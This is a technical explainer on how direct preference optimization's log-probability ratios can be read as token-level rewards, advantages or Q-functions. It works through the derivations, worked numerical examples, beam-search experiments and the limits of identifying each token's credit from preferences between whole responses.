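# Token-level rewards implied by direct preference optimization log-probability ratios

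## What is the log ratio in direct preference optimization, and why read it token by token?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The log ratio is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the trained model gives to a response and the probability that a fixed reference model gives to the same response. The reward in the subtitle is this log ratio multiplied by a constant called beta, and it serves as a score for the response.

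Language models write one token at a time, so anyone with both models can compute the log ratio for each token. Researchers have interpreted these per-token ratios as rewards that show which words made a response good or bad, and have used this interpretation to build training methods and error detectors.

DPO is widely used. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used DPO or one of its variants. Lambert places DPO in preference fine-tuning, a stage of training that mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

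### Tokens, policies and preference pairs

A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, a language model assigns every token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. The version of GPT-2 used in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. To produce a response, a program draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end.

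Reinforcement learning has its own words for this. The model is a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each action in each state. The action is the next token, and the state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens written so far. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response of $T$ tokens and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before the $t$-th, then the policy $\pi$ gives the whole response the probability

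$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

DPO trains on comparisons because people are poor at giving text numerical scores. Ziegler and colleagues found that labelers struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that in synthetic tests comparisons were almost as useful as scores. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gathered 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Each comparison amounts to a preference pair, made up of a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The labeler picks a summary but does not mark the sentence or word that determined the choice. Even the choice between whole summaries is noisy, as researchers on the project agreed with one another on only about 73% of the comparisons they checked.

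The usual way to get from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

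Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has about an 88% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference in rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them, a property DPO relies on.

### How PPO receives the learned reward

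DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two training steps after developers collect preferences. The first step is to fit a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues took a language model, added a layer that outputs one number for a prompt and summary, and trained it to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, which makes the labelers' choices as likely as possible under Bradley-Terry. In the second step, they trained the policy to write summaries with a high reward.

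Maximising the learned reward alone invites trouble, since the policy can find responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. The objective therefore includes a penalty for leaving the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

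KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over responses drawn from the policy. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Stiennon and colleagues explain that the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering and keeps it close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

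The standard algorithm for this objective is proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO samples responses from the current policy, estimates for each token whether the result was better or worse than expected from that prefix, and shifts the token's probability accordingly, within limits on the size of each shift. It needs a reward at every token, but the reward model judges only complete responses. Implementations such as the one in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) bridge the gap as follows, where $s_t$ is the prefix $(x, y_{<t})$:

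$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} \;+\; \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The last token receives the entire learned reward, and every other token receives only its share of the penalty. Reading the reward model's outputs at earlier positions is unlikely to give better token-level rewards. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) found those outputs almost always negative, whichever policy had written the response, and treats them as invalid. This is unsurprising, because the training loss constrains only the output at the last token.

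*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes its set-up as a bandit, a problem with one choice and one payoff. The model responds to a prompt and receives a reward, and the episode ends. Yet the same system applies its penalty at each token, and PPO also optimises token by token. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) call this a contradiction between how RLHF learns its reward and how it uses it.

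### The original derivation of DPO

DPO aims at the same penalised objective but needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop. In its original form it is a pure bandit method, with the whole response as one action. The derivation starts from a policy that tilts the reference model towards high rewards:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

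$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. It involves a sum over all possible responses, so it depends on the prompt and not on any particular response. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

If we put this expression for $r$ into the objective, the terms in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel and the objective becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

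For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. The best policy then gives them probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. Their log ratios are 0.380 and −0.620, and $\log Z$ is 0.620. Adding $\log Z$ to each log ratio returns the original rewards. Without it, both log ratios are 0.620 too low, but they still differ by exactly 1. If $\beta$ were 0.1 instead, the best policy would pick the better response more than 99.99% of the time.

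The example also shows why PPO can subtract the log ratio as a penalty while DPO treats it as a reward. At the optimum, the reward minus the penalty equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ for every response to the prompt $x$. The policy has shifted each response's probability until the penalty equals the response's reward in excess of that constant, so the log ratio can be used to recover the reward up to the same constant.

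Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model. With a vocabulary of 50,257 there are more than $10^{225}$ strings of 48 tokens, about the length of a short summary. DPO never has to compute it. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their rewards, and the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ drops out. What remains is a formula for the probability of a preference that contains nothing but two policies. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and asking it to make the recorded preferences likely gives the DPO loss, in which $\ell_\theta(y)$ is the log ratio of response $y$:

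$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_w) - \beta\,\ell_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \ell_\theta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

This is the reward model's loss with the reward replaced by $\beta$ times the log ratio, which is therefore called the "implicit reward". Training raises the log ratio of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, with larger updates for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

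### From the response to its tokens

The probability of a response is a product over tokens, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The log ratio of a response therefore splits exactly, with $s_t$ again standing for the prefix before token $t$:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta\,\Big(\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\Big).$$

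Each term on the right is an implicit token reward. DPO code computes these terms anyway, since it obtains the log-probability of a response by adding up those of its tokens. Take the prompt "What is 7 times 8?" and the response "It is 56", treated as three tokens without an end marker, with invented probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$:

| Token | Reference model | Trained policy | Ratio | Log ratio | Times beta |
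|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.223 | −0.022 |
| is | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 56 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 0.693 | 0.069 |
| Whole response | 0.16 | 0.256 | 1.60 | 0.470 | 0.047 |

The probabilities and ratios multiply down the columns, while the log ratios add. Suppose the labeler preferred this response to "It is 54", and training cut the probability of "54" from 0.20 to 0.05. The rejected response's log ratio is −1.609, or −0.161 after multiplying by beta. The margin between the two responses is 0.208, which corresponds to a 55% chance that a labeler prefers the correct answer. "It" and "is" follow the same prefixes in both responses, so they contribute equally to both totals, and the whole margin comes from the last token.

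This arithmetic holds for any two language models that share a vocabulary, even if neither was trained on preference pairs. Calling 0.069 a reward for "56" adds the claim that the number measures how much the token contributed to the quality of the response. Under the same interpretation, "It" receives a small penalty, even though it is a fine way to start the response. The trained policy may just have become more likely to start with "The answer" or with the number itself.

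The DPO loss does not directly support reading the log ratio token by token. It depends only on the total for each response, and Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that its gradient gives every token in a response the same weight. Differences between tokens can still emerge over many pairs, because training repeatedly pushes up a token that is common in preferred responses and rare in rejected ones, while the pushes on a token common in both tend to cancel. But this is a statistical tendency, and it would favour a stylistic habit that accompanies good answers as readily as the step that makes them good. Rafailov and colleagues give a proper argument for the token-level reading by rederiving DPO with single tokens as actions. Whether preferences between whole responses can determine each token's credit is a separate dispute.

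### Credit assignment

Reading the log ratio token by token is meant to help with credit assignment, the long-standing problem in reinforcement learning of deciding which actions deserve credit or blame for an outcome. With language models, the outcome is often a single verdict on a very long text. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem, puts a typical solution to a grade-school math exercise at around 500 tokens and reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on problems from the AIME 2025 competition. Several popular training methods give every token in a response the same credit. If the model makes one mistake at token 9,000 after sound reasoning, the sound steps get as much blame as the mistake. Zhang calls this a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter responses.

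PPO is meant to do better by using a value function, a second network that learns to predict the eventual reward from each prefix. A sharp drop in the prediction after a token suggests that the token did harm. But the network has to learn from rewards that arrive only at the end, and *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) motivates its method by observing that such sparse rewards make learning harder than dense ones, which arrive at every step. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) adds that for early tokens the predicted future reward may mainly reflect the penalties still to come, because the real goal is too distant to affect it much. That argument relies on discounting, the practice of counting later rewards for less. RLHF systems usually switch discounting off, as Stiennon and colleagues did, so the argument applies less to them.

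A token's credit can in principle be measured directly. Under Zhang's definition, this means replacing the token with another, letting the model continue from each version, and comparing the average outcomes. This takes a lot of computation, since ten continuations from each position in a 23,000-token solution would come to 230,000 continuations for one answer. Paying people to annotate each step is also expensive.

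Log ratios take very little work to obtain by comparison. Running the response once through the trained policy and once through the reference model gives a number for every token, with no labels needed beyond the preference pairs already used for DPO. However, Zhang lists ratios between policies among the signals that remain proxies for credit until someone has checked them against real continuations or interventions.

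## How does a preference-trained model come to be read as a Q-function?

DPO's original derivation treats a response as a single action, so it yields a reward for the whole response but not for individual tokens. Rafailov and colleagues redo the derivation with each token as a separate action. They arrive at the same loss, so training does not change, but they can now interpret each token's log ratio. Under their assumptions, it combines the token's own reward with the change, from one prefix to the next, in the reward still to come. Their paper takes its title from the Q-function of reinforcement learning, which gives the total future reward expected from taking a given action in a given state.

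### The token-level decision process

As before, states are prefixes and actions are tokens. The state $s_t$ is the prefix $(x, y_{<t})$, and appending $y_t$ gives the next state $s_{t+1}$, so transitions are deterministic. The process starts at $s_1 = x$ and stops at the end marker, after which there is no more reward. Prefixes only grow, so the process never revisits a state, and the possible responses to a prompt form a tree.

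Each token earns a reward $r(s_t, y_t)$, which may well be zero. Bradley-Terry then applies to the sums of these rewards over the two responses, whose lengths $T_w$ and $T_l$ may differ:

$$P(y^w \succ y^l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} r(s_t^w, y_t^w) - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} r(s_t^l, y_t^l)\right).$$

*DPO Meets PPO*, a concurrent paper, starts from the same formula. It is less restrictive than it looks, because any reward for a whole response fits it once the last token carries all of it, as in PPO. The training objective is the penalised one from before, written out by token:

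$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( r(s_t,y_t) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} \right)\right].$$

### From the Bellman equation to the log ratio

The soft value $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected total reward, net of penalties, that any policy can achieve from prefix $s$ onward. The soft Q-function $Q^*(s,a)$ is the corresponding quantity when the next token is fixed as $a$. "Soft" refers to the penalty, which keeps the best policy from always picking the single best token.

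Rafailov and colleagues split the penalty in two. They count $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ as if it were part of the reward, and they leave $-\beta \log \pi$ as a bonus for keeping several options open. The soft Bellman equation then links each token's Q to the value one step later:

$$Q^*(s_t,y_t) = r(s_t,y_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}), \qquad V^*(s_{T+1}) = 0.$$

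A token has a high Q if it earns reward, if it was probable under the reference model, or if it leads to a promising prefix. Because of the bonus, the value of a prefix is a softened maximum of the Qs of the possible next tokens, and the best policy is a softmax of them:

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_{a} e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}.$$

The softmax also turns a language model's raw outputs, its logits, into probabilities, which is why the logits, multiplied by $\beta$, can be read as a Q-function.

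So far the equations run from a reward to a policy. DPO needs the opposite direction. Taking the logarithm of the policy gives $\beta \log \pi^* = Q^* - V^*$. Substituting the Bellman equation for $Q^*$ and moving the reference term to the left gives the central identity:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

The left side is the implicit token reward. The right side is the token's true reward plus the value of the next prefix minus the value of the current one. A token that earns no reward itself can therefore have a high log ratio if the next prefix has a higher value than the current one.

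### Getting the DPO loss back

Adding the identity over a whole response makes almost all the values disappear. The value of each intermediate prefix enters once with a plus sign, as the place where one token ends, and once with a minus sign, as the place where the next begins. Only the two ends remain, and the value after the end marker is zero:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,y_t) = V^*(x) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

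Both responses in a preference pair start from the same prompt, so $V^*(x)$ cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, just as $\beta \log Z(x)$ did in the original derivation. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model being trained and maximising the likelihood of the recorded preferences then gives exactly the DPO loss.

The cancellation requires that both responses run to the end marker and that transitions be deterministic. If a labeler compared two unfinished drafts, the value of each draft's last prefix would stay in the sum, and these values generally differ. Transitions may not be deterministic when a tool returns random output in the middle of a response.

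### When the only reward comes at the end

In ordinary RLHF the learned reward arrives with the last token. The soft value then has a simple closed form. Before the last token $r$ is zero, and the two equations for $Q^*$ and $V^*$ combine into

$$e^{V^*(s)/\beta} = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{V^*(s \oplus a)/\beta},$$

where $s \oplus a$ is the prefix with $a$ appended. The exponentiated value of a prefix is the average, under the reference model, of the exponentiated values one token later. Repeating this until the response is complete turns it into an average over all the ways the reference model could finish:

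$$V^*(s_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[ e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \,\middle|\, s_t \right].$$

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) both derive this form. At the prompt, $V^*$ equals $\beta \log Z(x)$, so the constant that DPO cancels is the value of the empty response. The central identity reduces to $V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$ for every token but the last, and to the final reward minus $V^*(s_T)$ for the last token. Each implicit token reward is therefore a change in value, where the value of the finished text is its reward.

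A two-token example makes this concrete. Suppose the first token is A or B, each with reference probability 0.5. After A the reference model goes on to a correct answer 80% of the time, and after B only 20% of the time. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $\beta = 1$. The soft value is 0.620 at the prompt, 0.865 after A and 0.295 after B. The optimal policy's log ratios follow by subtraction:

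| Response | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then correct | 0.245 | 0.135 | 0.380 |
| A, then wrong | 0.245 | −0.865 | −0.620 |
| B, then correct | −0.325 | 0.705 | 0.380 |
| B, then wrong | −0.325 | −0.295 | −0.620 |

Every correct response has the same total because the total depends only on the final reward, but the split among tokens depends on the opening. After the weak opening B, getting the answer right adds 0.705 to the total because the response was likely to fail. After A, it adds only 0.135.

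The soft value is higher than the reference model's average reward, which is 0.5 at the prompt in this example, and the gap grows as $\beta$ shrinks. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a small $\beta$, the soft value is close to $1 + \beta \log p$, where $p$ is the reference model's chance of finishing correctly. If $\beta = 0.1$, a mistake that cuts this chance from 80% to 10% receives −0.208. If a later token then rules out a correct answer, that token receives −0.770. So even with a perfectly trained policy, the largest penalty can fall on the token that makes failure certain, some way after the mistake that made it likely.

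### Reward, advantage, Q-function and prefix sum

Papers in this area use several names for the log ratio. *TreeBoN* (2024), for instance, calls it an implicit token-level reward or advantage function, and then uses its partial sums to estimate the final reward. In the two-token example, the quantities behind these names take clearly different values for the response that begins with A and ends correctly:

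| Quantity | Formula | Token A | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token reward | $r(s_t,y_t)$ | 0 | 1 |
| Q-function without the reference term | $r(s_t,y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})$ | 0.865 | 1 |
| Q-function with the reference term | the line above $+\ \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)$ | 0.172 | 0.777 |
| Advantage | $r(s_t,y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$ | 0.245 | 0.135 |
| Prefix sum | advantages added up so far | 0.245 | 0.380 |

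The log ratio times $\beta$ is the advantage. It equals the token reward only if the value is the same before and after the token.

The two Q-functions, which differ by the reference term $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, are often confused. The logits correspond to the version with the reference term, up to a shift that is the same for every token at a given prefix. Subtracting $V^*$ from that version gives the scaled log-probability $\beta \log \pi^*$. To get the log ratio, $V^*$ must be subtracted from the version without the reference term, which Zhang uses. Rafailov and colleagues define $Q^*$ with the term but still call the log ratio the advantage, an inconsistency of $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ that does not affect the derivation of the loss.

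When the reward comes at the end, the prefix sum of an unfinished response equals $V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(x)$, so it ranks unfinished responses to the same prompt by how promising they are. *TreeBoN* uses this sum to guide its tree search. A single token's log ratio would be a poor guide there because it measures improvement, and a bad response has more room to improve. Prefix sums from different prompts are not comparable because each subtracts the unknown value of its own prompt.

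The terms "token reward", "advantage" and "Q-function" are easy to merge because all three quantities are equal (leaving the reference term out of the Q-function) when the token reward is defined as $\beta$ times the log ratio. The policy's probabilities add up to one at each prefix, so the soft value under this reward is zero everywhere and there is nothing to add or subtract between them. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves the same result for a reward equal to the log-probability, and shows that this reward differs from the true one only by potential-based shaping. Using the terms interchangeably is therefore correct for the log-ratio reward, but wrong for the reward that produced the preferences unless that reward also has zero soft value at every prefix.

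### Is every language model an optimal Q-function?

Rafailov and colleagues prove in Lemma 1 that reward functions and optimal Q-functions match one-to-one in the token-level process. Solving the Bellman equation for $r$ gives the reward for a Q-function. To show that different rewards have different Q-functions, suppose two different rewards had the same one. Working back from the ends of the responses, we must reach a token where the rewards differ but agree on everything after it. The values after that token are then equal, so the two Q-functions differ at the token, which contradicts the assumption. The argument requires the process to be a tree, because if it could return to an earlier state, "everything after it" might include the token itself.

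They conclude from the lemma that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, derive the same one-to-one map from the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a text into next-token probabilities. They show that reading the implied rewards off a model's logits takes work proportional to the length of the response, but computing the optimal logits for a given reward takes work that grows exponentially with length, because it requires summing over every possible continuation.

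The claim is true of any model. If we define each token's reward as $\beta$ times the log ratio between a policy and a reference model that gives every token nonzero probability, the policy is optimal for that reward by construction. This applies even to a network with random weights, or to a model trained with DPO after swapping the preferred and rejected responses. The swapped model would be optimal for a reward that favours what the labelers disliked.

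Preference data are not needed for this reading either. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which only makes example responses more likely, maximises the same objective as IQ-Learn, a method for inferring Q-functions from demonstrations. This makes stronger readings of the identity doubtful. *LC-ERD* (2026), for example, derives a reward from a pretrained model's logits and concludes that pretraining builds a reward for the logical consistency of the data. The algebra shows only that some reward exists under which the model's text is optimal. Pretraining on fallacious arguments would also produce such a reward, so experiments are needed to test whether the reward tracks logic.

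DPO adds the constraint that the reward implied by the model should account for the recorded preferences. The log-ratio form is flexible enough to meet this constraint. Theorem 1 of Rafailov and colleagues shows that, for any token-level reward, there is a policy whose log ratios give the same preference probabilities between complete responses and the same optimal policy. The log ratios need not match the original rewards, since many token-level rewards differ only by shaping and predict identical preferences. For example, shifting all the logits at a prefix by the same amount leaves the policy unchanged but changes the implied reward by the difference between the shifts at neighbouring prefixes.

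Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the training data determine how close the learned advantage comes to the true one. Zhang studies a related method that fits log ratios to known final rewards, and proves that if the fit is exact and the data cover every feasible response, the log ratio equals the change in soft value at every prefix. Zhang adds that the theorem does not describe what training a neural network will produce.

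The exact map of Blondel and colleagues treats the model as a table with a free entry for every prefix and next token. A real network must compute each entry from the text so far, even though the entry depends on the value of everything that might follow. For this case, they bound the KL divergence between the model's distribution over responses and the optimal one by $2T$ times the largest error in any logit, where $T$ is the number of tokens. With 500 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, the bound is 10, so the two distributions could still be very different.

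Still, it helps in practice that every policy is optimal for some reward. Rohatgi and colleagues study what happens when a separately learned value function steers a model token by token. In one of their examples, small errors in the values compound with length until the output distribution is badly wrong. They also show that this compounding does not occur if the values are exactly right for some reward, even a mistaken one. Values computed from log ratios always meet that condition, so they are consistent from one prefix to the next even when they are wrong about what people want.

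### Earlier work on inverting the Bellman equation

The inversion comes from work on control and robotics. Rafailov and colleagues credit IQ-Learn, published in 2021, with first using the relation to recover rewards from Q-functions in imitation learning. Inverse preference learning then applied it to preferences, but still needed a reinforcement learning loop. Both methods relied on discounting future rewards, which the token-level proof does not require.

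Contrastive preference learning removed the loop. It assumes that people prefer the behaviour with less regret, meaning the one that falls less short of the best available, so it compares summed advantages instead of summed rewards. For complete responses to the same prompt, both comparisons give identical preference probabilities, because the summed advantage is the summed reward minus $V^*(x)$. The probabilities differ when people compare fragments.

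### Searching by likelihood

Before this work, several groups had improved a model's responses by searching over continuations with a separate value network as a guide. At the prompt, such a search looks for the next $K$ tokens that maximise the rewards collected on the way, including the reference term, plus the value of the prefix reached. Rafailov and colleagues substitute the central identity into this objective. The values cancel as they did in the loss:

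$$\sum_{t=1}^{K}\Big( r(s_t,y_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\Big) + V^*(s_{K+1}) = V^*(x) + \sum_{t=1}^{K} \beta \log \pi^*(y_t \mid s_t).$$

If the policy is optimal, searching for its most likely continuation is equivalent to searching with the reward and the value function, so there is no need to train a value network. This search scores each continuation by its plain likelihood under the policy. Unlike the prefix sum, this score penalizes continuations that are improbable under the reference model. (The paper prints the constant $V^*(x)$ with a minus sign, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

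To test this, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues, using three values of $\beta$. They then generated summaries for 256 held-out posts with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each one and retains the most likely results. GPT-4 compared each summary with the one labelers had preferred. Five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15 points over a single beam, about as much as other researchers had reported for search with a value function. With more beams, the summaries grew much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour longer summaries.

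The gain from beam search is consistent with the theory but is weak evidence for it. Rafailov and colleagues generated text at temperature 1.0, so the single-beam baseline was probably ordinary sampling, which sometimes picks unlikely tokens. Beam search avoids such tokens in any language model. Running the same search on the pre-DPO model would show how much of the gain depends on preference training. With 256 posts, each win rate also has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

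A wider search over an accurate Q-function should usually help. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline at wide beams to over-optimisation, in which the search finds text that scores well only because of errors in the learned reward. They found a similar pattern in a 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO on the same dataset, where two beams improved and shortened the summaries, while more than two made them longer and worse. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a possible mechanism. DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the preference data, but length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance on text that the trained policies wrote themselves.

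The sample outputs also suggest a simpler cause. With 20 beams, one summary copies sentences from the post, adds "A:" and then reproduces the post from its beginning. Once a model starts copying, each next token is close to certain, so a search for likely text tends to continue the copy.

*Supervised Optimism Correction* (2025) describes the over-optimism in terms of Q-values. Beam search keeps the tokens with the highest implicit Q, so it favours those whose Q is overestimated, particularly after prefixes that training rarely covered. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the general effect. If one candidate out of $n$ is correct, its true quality exceeds that of the others by $\Delta$, and the scores contain noise of size $\sigma$, then noise raises the score of the best-scoring wrong candidate by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$, which grows with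 $n$. Search is likely to help only up to about $1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$ candidates.

They tested this on 5,975 reasoning questions with three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, searching over whole reasoning steps. When each model scored steps by its own likelihood, averaged over tokens, search with four beams did no better than single-sample decoding for Qwen2.5, and did worse by 5.4 points for Llama 3.1 and 3.9 points for Mistral. With a process reward model as the scorer, the same search gained 3.4 points for Qwen2.5, 6.2 for Llama 3.1 and 8.9 for Mistral. The study did not isolate the effect of DPO, and its search differs from the token-level one, but it shows that likelihood can be too noisy to guide reasoning even in post-trained models.

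Beam search can fail even with perfectly accurate soft values, as Rohatgi and colleagues show with a constructed example. Responses are strings of zeros and ones, and the reference model picks each digit at random. Any string that starts with 1 earns a reward of 0.5. A string that starts with 0 earns 1 if its entire second half is zeros, and nothing otherwise. For the small $\beta$ they choose, strings that start with 1 have the higher soft value until halfway, because all their continuations earn a reward while very few of the others do. Beam search therefore discards every string that starts with 0, and so earns only 0.5, unless its width is exponential in the string length. For strings of 20 digits, it would need more than 512 beams. Sampling from the optimal policy without search earns about two thirds on average when the strings are long. Likelihood search fails in the same way, because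 the reference model is uniform here and ranking prefixes by likelihood under the optimal policy gives the same order as ranking them by value.

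## Do preferences between whole responses determine the credit of each token?

Even unlimited comparisons between whole responses would not determine the reward of each token. Such comparisons depend only on each response's total reward, which can be divided among its tokens in infinitely many ways. DPO selects one division because a policy's probabilities must add up to one, and that division depends on the reference model as well as on the labelers. Real datasets also cover only a tiny share of the possible responses, which means that many policies with different token credits fit the data equally well.

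### Token rewards that no comparison can tell apart

Suppose two token-level reward functions, $r$ and $r'$, give the same preference probability for every pair of complete responses to a prompt $x$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that probability determines the difference between the two responses' total rewards. Each response's total under $r'$ therefore equals its total under $r$ plus a constant $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt.

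Now let $\Phi(s)$ be the sum of $r' - r$ over the tokens from the start of the response to the end of prefix $s$, minus $c(x)$. There is only one way to reach a given prefix, so this sum has a single value. Appending a token $a$ adds that token's own difference, which gives

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s \oplus a) - \Phi(s).$$

The function $\Phi$ equals zero at every complete response. Conversely, if any $\Phi$ is zero at complete responses, we can add to each token's reward the value of $\Phi$ after that token minus its value before. The intermediate terms cancel, so the total reward of every response to the prompt $x$ changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(x)$. Two token rewards therefore produce the same preferences exactly when they differ in this way.

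Adding the change in a function of the state to the reward is called potential-based shaping, and the function is called the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that shaping preserves the optimal policy. They also showed that, without further assumptions about the decision process, any other change to the reward apart from rescaling may lead to a worse policy. They wanted to speed up learning by adding intermediate rewards. The theorem complicates credit assignment, because two reward functions can give the same token very different rewards and still have the same optimal policy.

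Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a similar result for processes with discounting and random transitions. Comparisons of full trajectories determine the reward up to shaping and arbitrary changes to unreachable transitions. The shaping potential must be the same at every starting state in their result, but it can vary between prompts for language models because preference pairs never compare responses to different prompts.

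Observing the optimal policy directly would not help. This is the setting of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that for any policy that gives every action some probability, one can choose any value function $v$ and find exactly one reward that fits both. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the version for a fixed number of steps, with a value of zero at the end. In the notation of DPO, that reward is

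$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + v(s) - v(s \oplus a).$$

Suppose a response consists of two tokens, each A or B. There are six token rewards, two for the first token and two for the second after each possible first token. Comparisons between the four possible responses determine only three independent differences in total reward, so three numbers remain free, one for each unfinished prefix (the prompt alone, the prompt followed by A, and the prompt followed by B). Cao and colleagues reach the same count from the policy. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards but only $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities, so $n$ numbers remain free.

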